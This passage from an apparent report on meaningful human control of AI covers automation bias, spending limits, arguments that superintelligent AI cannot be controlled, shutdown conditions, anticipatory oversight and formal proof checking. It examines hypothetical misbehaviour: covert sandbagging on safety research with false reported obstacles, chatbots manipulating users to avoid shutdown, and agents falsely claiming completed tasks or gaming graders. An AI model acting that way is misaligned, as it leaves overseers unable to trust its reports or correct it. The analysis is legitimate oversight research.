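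Having a system explain itself does not necessarily help overseers tell faulty outputs from sound ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people tasks from three datasets and the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's recommendations. The AI's help improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

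In signal-detection terms, the explanations seem to have made people more trusting without making them more sensitive to the difference between right and wrong answers. An overseer who moved from moderate to trusting in the table above would catch 7 faults instead of 12. Sensitivity probably didn't improve because a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the output is wrong. Even then, as Robbins argued, the overseer needs some standard for judging the explanation.

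Two recent papers apply signal detection theory. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people assess hypotheses, as the sepsis program described by Buijsman does. Accuracy can stay the same while the amount of evidence people require before deciding changes. With the hypothesis-driven kind, people's thresholds stayed close to what they were without AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines AI overseers that are given a step-by-step account of how another system reached its recommendation. It tests whether a more elaborate account makes errors harder to catch or only makes the overseer more suspicious, and finds a shift in the threshold. These results may not carry over to people, but they show that an account of a system's reasoning can change an overseer's verdict without improving it.

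Broader studies of people working with AI are no more encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which most researchers would call a small difference. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

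*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, now covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperform people without it (g = 0.53, interval from 0.45 to 0.61), but do worse than whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone (g = −0.35, interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall is larger than the one Vaccaro and colleagues found, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have grown. There is no sign that several years of better AI and interfaces have removed it.

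A human check on a superior system can still be worthwhile despite these averages, because most performance measures count every error equally. The moderate overseer in the example above would lower the system's score from 98% to 94.3% but prevent 12 of its 20 faults. If the faults are wrongful arrests and the wrongly stopped outputs are short delays, the overseer is worth having. Still, the averages undermine the assumption that adding a person to a system makes it better.

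The effect of general knowledge about AI is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a preregistered experiment on a national security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore make some overseers more prone to automation bias. However, the experiment did not assign participants their level of knowledge, and people who have learned a lot about AI probably differ in other ways too.

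Military experience may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military participants had better calibrated views of AI and were less susceptible to the bias. The paper credits training in decision-making, including AI-specific training, with reducing the risk. According to the paper, reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce the opposite tendency, rejecting good advice from a machine. The Patriot crews were trained soldiers too, but their training had taught them automation bias as a matter of doctrine, so the content of the training is presumably what matters.

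AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, make the overseer's job harder. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an overseer has to keep an accurate mental picture of a large and varied stream of information while the agent works. When decisions become routine, people judge quickly and by habit, and early evidence suggests that they mostly supervise coding agents this way. A programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands is unlikely to study the next one. More explanation may not help, because it gives the programmer more to read.

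Other methods look more promising. Sterz and colleagues report that people who meet deliberate errors during training can become better at finding errors in the real system. They also suggest that overseers judge a case for themselves before they see the system's output, because seeing the output first draws their attention to whatever agrees with it. Making people think first seems to partly reduce this effect, though they like the system less. Training with errors teaches overseers how the system fails, and judging first gives them independent knowledge of the case, but neither method shows them the system's reasons.

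Governments have mostly written oversight into policy without checking whether people can provide it. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies and compared the oversight they call for with the evidence. Some policies rely on the power to override an algorithm, and others also call for overseers to understand it or avoid relying on it too much. Green found little evidence that people can do any of these things reliably, or that explanations improve oversight. The policies can also do harm by creating a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, and by shifting the blame to frontline staff, as Elish feared.

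Green would require evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before an agency relies on their oversight. That might be too strict if it meant waiting for proof in every case, and Sterz and colleagues note that people have caught automated errors in some settings. But the agency should still have to show that oversight works. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly calls oversight effective only if human involvement tangibly improves outcomes.

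*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a trade-off between checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which would be expensive to run in every setting where people oversee AI. A bank's checklist, for example, would record only that a reviewer had a stop button and attended a course. As a middle option, the bank could slip 20 refusals it knows to be wrong into the reviewer's pile of 1,000 and count how many the reviewer stops.

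### Limits set in advance

If people are often bad at using a veto, one answer is to rely on it less. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices from an account with a daily spending limit of €2,000. Bad payments can't cost the company more than that each day, whether the overseer catches 12 faults in 20 or none. The limit works even if nobody understands why the agent made a particular payment.

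Several proposals after the Patriot shootdowns relied on limits of this kind. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which is a limit on area. The British inquiry thought the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, the system might never have classified the Tornado as a missile, in which case the crew's ignorance would not have mattered. A limit on time could also have worked, because if the rules had required the crew to wait briefly before firing, the Tornado's changing course would probably have shown that it was not a missile.

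Each limit has a drawback. An anti-radiation missile would have got closer to the battery during the waiting time. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriots' permission to fire without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask first. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Patriots had engaged all nine earlier missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none had caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

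Signal detection theory helps explain why some limits are better than others. A ban on all firing, like an overseer who stops everything, doesn't distinguish a friendly jet from a missile. A corridor is more discriminating, because friendly aircraft can fly along it and ballistic missiles mostly won't. Whoever draws the corridor builds some understanding of the situation into the limit, so the crew need less of it during their one minute. An enemy who learns where the corridor is may use it too, so somebody has to keep checking that the limit still suits the situation.

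The people who set a limit usually have more time to think than the overseer, but the overseer may not be able to make up for their mistakes. The Patriot's classification criteria were a limit that programmers set in advance, and the Tornado met them. The standby setting before the F-18 shootdown limited permissions, but it failed when somebody lifted it without realising what would follow. The company's €2,000 cap would fail in a similar way if the agent could also change suppliers' bank details, because other staff might then send much larger sums to the wrong accounts.

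A limit can also determine which cases reach a person. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a classifier proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate. The person can give full attention to the doubtful cases and needs to know how to choose between the remaining answers, but not how the classifier works. Someone still has to choose the probability and check that it holds for the cases the system now receives.

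Organisations can also divide up the oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer who checks single outputs in real time from developers who watch a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. The Patriot's developers could have studied its misclassifications for months, while a person in the battery had a minute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes, with a human decision on each case that exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable people, and only monitoring for the rest.

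Limits work best when designers can identify the dangerous actions in advance and the system can do its job without them. An agent that answers customers' questions doesn't need to move money, so a company loses nothing by forbidding that. But a Patriot missile battery has to be able to fire, and an agent that maintains a database has to be able to change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that monitoring such agents requires a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. If the agent deletes 400 records one night, it may be removing duplicates or destroying the only copies. A rule against deletion would prevent both, but if the company can't accept that rule, somebody has to be able to find out which is happening before the records are gone.

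## Which parts of the standard can still be met when the system is more capable than its overseers?

A database expert who looks into the 400 deleted records can probably tell whether they were duplicates. That check fails if the agent knows the database better than anyone who might inspect its work. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that systems that don't surpass people at everything can also be hard to control if organisations use them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Superior capability damages some elements of meaningful human control more than others, and it may even improve one of them.

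### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would play next. Yampolskiy (2019) writes in *Unpredictability of AI* that they could predict only that it would try to win.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a general proof that no person can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system that is smarter than any human. A person who could predict every decision could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. Someone with a copy of the system could predict its decisions by running it, but would still be relying on a machine they couldn't match. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make forecasts that are better than chance.

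In chess, forecasts of the result even improve as the moves become harder to predict. The usual rating formula gives the stronger player's expected share of the points, where d is the difference between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 700 points gives 98%. So a program whose moves baffle its opponent will also almost certainly win.

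Chess, like Go, is an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who has won and every legal move is acceptable. Yampolskiy notes that outside such games, many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, most of them have bad side effects, and people may be able to state the goal only vaguely, such as "make the world better". Suppose a hospital tells a very capable system to shorten its waiting list. The managers can confidently predict a shorter list, but the system might achieve it by treating patients sooner or by making it harder for them to register.

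Foreseeing the outcome is therefore enough when the overseers' measure of the outcome covers everything they care about, or when firm limits make every available method tolerable. The hospital could meet the second condition by letting the system schedule operating theatres but not change the registration rules. Either condition is enough only if the system is trying to do what its overseers think it is, and they may not be able to tell, just as a weaker chess player may not notice a very strong opponent losing on purpose.

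### What the system can do, and why it did it

Functional understanding includes knowing what a system cannot do, which is hard to learn about a system more capable than its testers. If they spend a week trying to get it to break into a network and it never succeeds, it might still be able to do so by a method they haven't thought of. Yampolskiy takes the term "cognitive uncontainability" for this problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In the strong form of the problem, the system knows facts that people don't and can use them in strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. He quotes a comparison in which people of the tenth century could not have contained people of the twentieth, although both were biologically human.

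Overseers can still learn some of a system's limits by studying its surroundings. In another example that Yampolskiy quotes, chemistry is so well understood that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is much less understood, and ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. An overseer can therefore be more confident about the limits of a system that only operates pumps than about one that talks to a thousand employees, even if the same model runs both.

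Understanding a system's reasons also becomes harder as it grows more capable. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations. His example is a neural network that approves mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but useless. An explanation citing only the two most important facts would be readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

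He supports this with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions may therefore have no accurate explanation shorter than the model itself.

This shows that such decisions are possible, but not that they include the ones people most need to understand. It also sets a standard that almost no human explanation meets, not even a judge's published reasons. An incomplete explanation is useful if what it includes would reveal the kind of fault the overseer is looking for.

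Yampolskiy's other example is more encouraging than he intends. A chess program might explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct, and warns that such proofs can be too long or too complex for people. If the opponent had three possible replies at each of the 11 turns before mate, the proof would contain 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. No player would check them all by hand, but a simple program that knows the rules could, even if it played terrible chess. So a person can sometimes confirm a decision they could never have found. But most good sacrifices don't force mate. The program estimates that its position will be better later, and no short list of moves proves it right. Decisions about hiring or military strategy are more like these sacrifices.

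### The argument that control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, combines these limits with results from many other fields and concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. The part of the argument that depends on comprehension can be set out as follows:

1. A controller can fully control a system only if it has an accurate model of that system.
2. People cannot predict all the decisions of a system smarter than they are, or understand every accurate explanation of those decisions.
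3. So people cannot have an accurate model of such a system.
4. So they cannot fully control it.
5. When a system could cause human extinction, anything less than full control is not enough.

The first premise rests on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who proved that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. In practice, a thermostat works well enough without a model of the weather or the walls. It just turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that this kind of regulator can never be perfect, because it detects a disturbance only through the error it is supposed to prevent. That is true, but an error of half a degree hardly matters in a heated room. The theorem does not rule out controllers that are imperfect but good enough.

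The second premise is plausible, but the third doesn't quite follow from it, because a controller may not need a model of everything. A prison guard can know that a wall is too high to climb without knowing what the prisoners are thinking. But a very capable prisoner may find another way out that the guard has overlooked.

Other proofs in the paper are less relevant to the kind of control that overseers need. One concerns an AI that obeys every order literally and is told to disobey. Whatever it does, it breaks the order. This shows that no system can obey every conceivable order, but soldiers can't either, and no account of meaningful human control requires it. Another proof, which Yampolskiy takes from Alfonseca and colleagues, concerns programs that would check whether other programs are harmful. A program could be written to run some calculation and then harm people if the calculation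 ever finishes. To judge every such program correctly, a checker would have to determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the proof applies only to checking arbitrary programs. Engineers can choose to build programs they are able to check, and he thinks a simple program for noughts and crosses can be fully verified. A large neural network is much harder to verify.

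The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. An army can decide that a drone's error rate is acceptable, but Yampolskiy holds that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". He repeated the point at a conference in December 2025, according to The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025), saying, "You can't indefinitely control something way smarter than you". The word "indefinitely" matters because small risks add up over time. If control had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is a powerful argument if a single failure would be final and the yearly risk never falls, but if people can recover from failures and learn from them, it is only a reason to expect accidents, as with most technologies.

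### Control through limits, incentives and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view behind the pessimistic argument. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People may be unable to stop AI from becoming more capable, but they can decide how much power to give it. They can keep control through measures such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limiting a system's access to what its task requires, without having to understand or approve each decision.

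Chess is another example. A grandmaster has almost no chance against the best programs in an ordinary game, but would probably win a slow one if the program started without its queen. The program would be just as good at choosing moves, but it would be missing its most powerful piece.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on incentives. A business loses money if it can't control a system that keeps making mistakes, so it has a reason to keep control. Where the mistakes would harm other people, Narayanan and Kapoor look to regulation. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in dangerous settings and more human work to consist of specifying and overseeing what AI does. They have since stressed that by "normal" they don't mean predictable, and their case for control doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing what the technology will do to society.

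The reply is a good objection to inferring that people cannot control a system because they cannot comprehend it. Critch and Krueger likewise define control partly as what people need when comprehension has failed. But they point out that shutting down a machine is up to its owner, and that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and are hard to shut down by legitimate means. They call AI "prepotent" if it would change the world on a scale people could neither stop nor reverse, and ask why anyone should build it if AI without that power could be highly beneficial.

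One answer is competition. A company that gives its system a bank account and permission to negotiate contracts may earn more than a rival that doesn't, at least until something goes wrong. Limits on power have to survive that pressure every year, whereas capability only has to increase. Sienicki and Sienicki express the relationship as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, and a growing gap between them does not by itself mean that control is inadequate. The formula still helps show where the disagreement lies. Yampolskiy treats the limits of human comprehension as a ceiling on control, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions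 to raise control without requiring any individual to become smarter.

They are probably right that institutions can do this where access is easy to restrict. But whoever chooses the restrictions needs some idea of what the system could do with the access it keeps. A €2,000 daily limit on payments from an account is weaker if the system can persuade an employee to raise it.

### Knowing when to stop the system

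The ability to intervene seems to be the element that depends least on understanding, but *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows mathematically why intervention still depends on it. The paper's example is a highly competent chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible. It could undermine a user's control by steering the conversation so that the user never wants to leave, or by opening a new window after the user has asked it to stop.

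They model a person who can request shutdown (H = 0) and a system that then shuts down (S = 0) or doesn't. U measures how good the result is for the person, with zero as a neutral level. The person is properly in control of shutdown if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience.** If the person requests shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any other systems it has created: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the condition covers requests the person would not normally make.
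- **Vigilance.** The person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe (o), letting the system continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down: if E[U | o] < E[U with S = 0 | o], then H = 0.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would not itself leave the person worse off than the neutral level: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the system is beneficial on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant person asks for shutdown and the obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution means that always shutting down has a value of zero or more.

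Caution requires that a system not make itself too indispensable to shut down. Without caution, a system that runs a city's electricity might obey every shutdown request, but no sensible person would ever make one.

Obedience is a property of the system, but vigilance requires the person to understand enough to know when to stop it. They don't have to follow the system's calculations, but they do have to decide correctly whether it should keep running, given what they can see of how good or bad the results will be. A person who knows nothing can meet this condition by always requesting shutdown, but then the system is useless. Carey and Everitt note that more information about what the system will do lets a person be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

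An invented example shows how much can be lost when an overseer lacks understanding. A system proposes 100 plans. Ninety are good and worth 10 points each, and the other 10 are harmful. A stopped plan is worth zero points.

| The overseer | Best policy and total value if each harmful plan costs 50 | Best policy and total value if each harmful plan costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Can recognise harmful plans | Stop those 10: 900 | Stop those 10: 900 |
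| Cannot tell the plans apart | Let all run: 400 | Stop all: 0 |

The second overseer is vigilant in both columns, because the definition requires only the best decision on the available information. This overseer lets ten harmful plans go ahead in the first column and gives up 90 good ones in the second. As systems become more capable, harmful plans may become harder to recognise and more damaging, which would move overseers towards the bottom right of the table.

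Carey and Everitt make the system responsible for keeping the person vigilant, so a system that deceives the person or withholds information to avoid shutdown fails their test. Existing methods don't ensure this vigilance. One method compensates the system for being shut down with a reward calculated to leave it no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request, but the system may still create other systems that won't shut down. An improved version solves that problem by making the system prepare for either instruction without trying to influence which one it gets, but it gives the system no reason to inform the person properly. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that would meet all three of their conditions, but concede that applying it directly requires knowing the person's true values. Engineers who knew those values could simply build a system to pursue them.

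### Serving people's reasons without obeying them

Tracking is the part of the standard that greater capability might improve, because a system that notices more facts and understands people better can respond to more of their reasons. Yampolskiy illustrates the possibilities with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
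- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from exercise.

Further down this list, the car responds to more distant reasons, in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sense, and the passenger's words matter less. Yampolskiy concludes that people can be protected or respected, but not both. The second car looks like a counterexample, since it safely does what the passenger asked. He answers that such compromises guarantee neither safety nor control, which is true but matters less if you don't need a guarantee.

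His comparison with babies is more troubling, because babies are far better off for having much more capable beings look after them, but they are not in control. Carey and Everitt prove something similar about systems they call "shutdown aligned", which shut down whenever they should, whether or not anyone asks. In the chatbot example, a system could manipulate the user, work out what the user really wants and do that instead of what the user says, and still be shutdown aligned. But if the user came to want simply to be obeyed, the same behaviour would make them worse off than having no chatbot. An obedient system that keeps its user vigilant remains useful after such a change, as long as the user stays vigilant.

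Better tracking therefore cannot replace the ability to intervene. Tracking also becomes harder to confirm as systems become more capable. The tracking condition requires someone to show that the system responds to the right reasons, but when a very capable system rejects a plan its overseers like, they may not know whether it has seen a better reason or is pursuing a different goal.

### When good behaviour depends on the task

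If overseers can't follow a system's decisions, they have to rely heavily on its record. A long run of successes is evidence of future success only under similar conditions. For ordinary machines, the conditions that matter are usually physical, such as fog or snow. A capable AI system may also respond to what it infers about a task's purpose, so it can behave differently on two tasks that require exactly the same work.

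Suppose a company uses a very capable model to write code for its research. The model completes 60% of the tasks it identifies as ordinary product work, but only 40% of equally hard tasks it identifies as safety research. Its reports don't reveal that it put less effort into the safety tasks.

A gap of this size could easily go unnoticed in a general test record. If one task in twenty were safety research, the model's overall score would be 59% instead of 60%, which would not raise suspicion. To find the gap, a tester would have to suspect it and compare the model's performance on the same kind of work under different descriptions, just as a tester had to think of showing the wolf classifier a husky in the snow.

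A system that covertly underperforms could also meet the first of Carey and Everitt's conditions while failing the second. It could shut down promptly whenever asked, yet give its overseers no reason to ask. An open refusal would be less obedient in the everyday sense but would keep them better informed. Because the work is hard, a poor result is weak evidence that anything is wrong, and researchers who cannot solve a problem themselves may not be surprised that the model couldn't either.

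Because capable systems might behave like this, overseers can't assume that a system's record on one kind of task carries over to another just because the tasks look alike to them. This weakens one common defence of relying on foreseeability alone, although an invented case can't show how often such behaviour would occur.

### Moving control to before the action

If people can't judge a system's actions as they happen, they might exercise control earlier. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI agents. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a woman who leads a research group. If she approved each reply, she would gain little from the agent, but monthly totals alone would leave out much of what she cares about.

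Under their proposal, she writes a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards she inspects what it did, revises the agenda and starts the next round.

Inspection matters because a series of defensible decisions can add up to something she would reject. The agent may have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But if students tend to ask at short notice, most of the people it turns away will be students she has a duty to supervise. She may not realise that the agenda needs to mention this until she sees the pattern.

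Under the proposal, the overseer needs to know her own commitments well enough to write them down, and to judge whether the model's pattern of behaviour fits them. She doesn't have to predict each reply or know how the model produces it. Baum and colleagues regard this as a practical way of tracking distant reasons. It suits a system that is faster than its overseer, or better than she is at finding means to her chosen ends.

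This kind of oversight works much less well when a system conceals things, because the overseer inspects logs and the agent's own justifications for its choices. If an agent did worse work on some tasks and recorded plausible but false obstacles, the overseer might revise the agenda to deal with them. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not. The computer's state provided an independent check in those tests, but there may be no such check for research that nobody else can do.

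The rules for handing back decisions have a similar weakness. They can specify a level of uncertainty or an unusual kind of request, but someone has to think of the warning sign in advance, and the agent or a separate monitor has to recognise it. A strategy the overseer would never have thought of may not trigger any of these rules. The proposal also includes firm limits on what the agent can access, which don't depend on recognising warning signs in the same way.

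The method also depends on learning from mistakes, so people have to be able to recover from them. The group leader can apologise to a student and change the agenda for the following week. If an agent controls a dangerous laboratory, people might not get another chance after a mistake.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented agendas and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. Part of their response is that an overseer who has a duty to guard against a certain kind of harm is answerable for it when it happens. She must explain and justify what she did, even if she was not at fault and couldn't have foreseen the particular event. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid at the time. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough.

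Strict answerability is a sensible way to make sure that somebody owes the injured person an answer, but it doesn't fully satisfy the tracing condition. That condition requires a person who is in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and there may be no such person if the system can do things that nobody has thought of. Under strict answerability, a student knows whom to ask about the cancelled meetings, but the person who must answer is no better able to prevent the next harm.

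For Baum and colleagues' method to work, an agent's instructions must preserve the reasons behind them, people must be able to compare the agent's behaviour with those instructions, and revisions must reliably take effect. They think current practice doesn't meet these requirements, and that organisations should put off high-risk uses until it does. People can make that decision even if they understand very little about a system, because not knowing what it might do is itself a good reason to wait.

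## Can AI assistants supply the understanding that human overseers lack?

A company that can't tell why its agent deleted 400 records could ask a second AI system to find out. This assistant would read the agent's commands, compare the deleted records with those that remain, and give the manager a report they can judge. The report might show that 397 of the records were exact duplicates and list the three that weren't. AI-assisted oversight means using AI systems to help people check or direct other AI systems. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the broader term "scalable oversight" for assessing AI on tasks where people lack the expertise, money or time to assess it well.

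The idea is appealing because the manager has to understand only the report. But the manager relies on the assistant and might not notice if it misread the database. A third system could check the assistant, but then somebody would have to check the third system, so adding more systems doesn't help unless something stops this regress.

### Who checks the assistant?

The regress may stop because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He had reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding those two factors, but anyone can check them with pencil and paper. Even if the factors came from an untrustworthy source, the multiplication would expose a wrong answer.

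An overseer can check an assistant's report of a fault when the assistant supplies the evidence. If the assistant says that a certain file makes a program crash, the overseer can open the file in the program and see whether it does. A report that the program has no faults comes with no such evidence, so the overseer has to trust that the assistant looked hard enough.

Some faults are also hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, such as an online shop that lets customers use the same discount code twice. Nothing crashes, so automated tools rarely detect these bugs. Language models can search for them, and the simplest of the four methods Anthropic tried worked best. But a person who knows the shop's policy still has to decide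 whether the second discount is a mistake.

Another way to stop the regress is to choose an assistant that is weaker than the system it checks but that people have tested for longer. A company that has used an older model for two years may know its typical mistakes, and the older model may be less able to deceive. But it may not understand the stronger system's work. Its good record also comes from checking ordinary work, and the stronger system may have learned to produce work that gets past a checker. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. An assistant that catches 95% of ordinary mistakes might catch far fewer of those made by a system that has learned to get past it.

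The remaining option is to check the claim with a simple mechanical procedure, so that nobody has to trust an assistant's judgement. This works best for mathematical proofs.

### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI system states the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof and force the model to try again. The regress ends with the kernel because experts can examine it thoroughly and then use it to check every proof.

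On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which are spaces with lengths and angles, that have infinitely many dimensions. An operator moves the points of such a space by a linear rule. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor must keep at least one closed subspace within itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. A closed subspace includes every point that its own points come arbitrarily close to. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

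A person who can't follow the five pages can still have excellent reasons to believe the result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the auditing website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from its source files and ran three separate checkers on it, all of which accepted it. The auditors found no placeholders for missing steps, and no axioms beyond the three that Lean proofs normally use. They also tested one of the checkers by leaving a necessary axiom off its list of permitted axioms, and it correctly rejected the proof.

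The audit also helps with a disagreement that few people could settle by reading. In 2023 the mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing for the opposite answer. Claude's theorem contradicts both, so even someone who understands none of the three papers can know that both arguments contain an error.

This person does have to understand the statement that the kernel checked, because the kernel can't check whether it is the statement people care about. The audit therefore began by checking which kind of space the formal statement used and whether it had weakened any of the conditions. Small changes to the wording would have greatly changed what was proved.

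| Claim: some operator has no invariant subspace of the required kind | Could a proof pass? | What a pass would show |
|---|---|---|
| As Claude proved it | Yes | The answer to the open problem |
| With a Banach space, which needs lengths but not angles, instead of a Hilbert space | Yes | A result that Enflo and Charles Read had already obtained in the 1980s |
| Without "infinite-dimensional" | Yes | Almost nothing, since a one-dimensional space has no smaller subspace except zero |
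| Without "closed" | No | Nothing, because the claim would be false |

The last row looks harmless because the checker would catch the mistake. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the proof fails without the word "closed", and separately proved that the altered claim is false. Applying the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point gives points whose combinations form an invariant subspace. This subspace is too small to fill the whole space, although it need not be closed.

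But suppose another system had tried to prove the opposite, that every operator has an invariant subspace, and had left out the same word. The argument just given would then be a correct proof, and every checker would accept it. A reader who didn't notice the missing word would conclude that the answer to the famous problem was yes, when it is no.

Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less work than following its proof. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents began to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the proof has about 13 million lines and contains 29,511 theorems. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take about 150 days. The theorem's statement fits on one line, and according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a program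 confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Lean's standard mathematical library. That check helps only because many people can read the library's version and would complain if it were wrong.

People who check a proof by reading it depend on how well it is written. That August, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced another result, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, an expert in the field at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine the paper was "so poorly written" that its quality became a problem in itself.

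### A correct proof about 123 libraries

In software, the difference between what a proof shows and what people want to know tends to be larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) reports that the project required a billion lines of formal proof.

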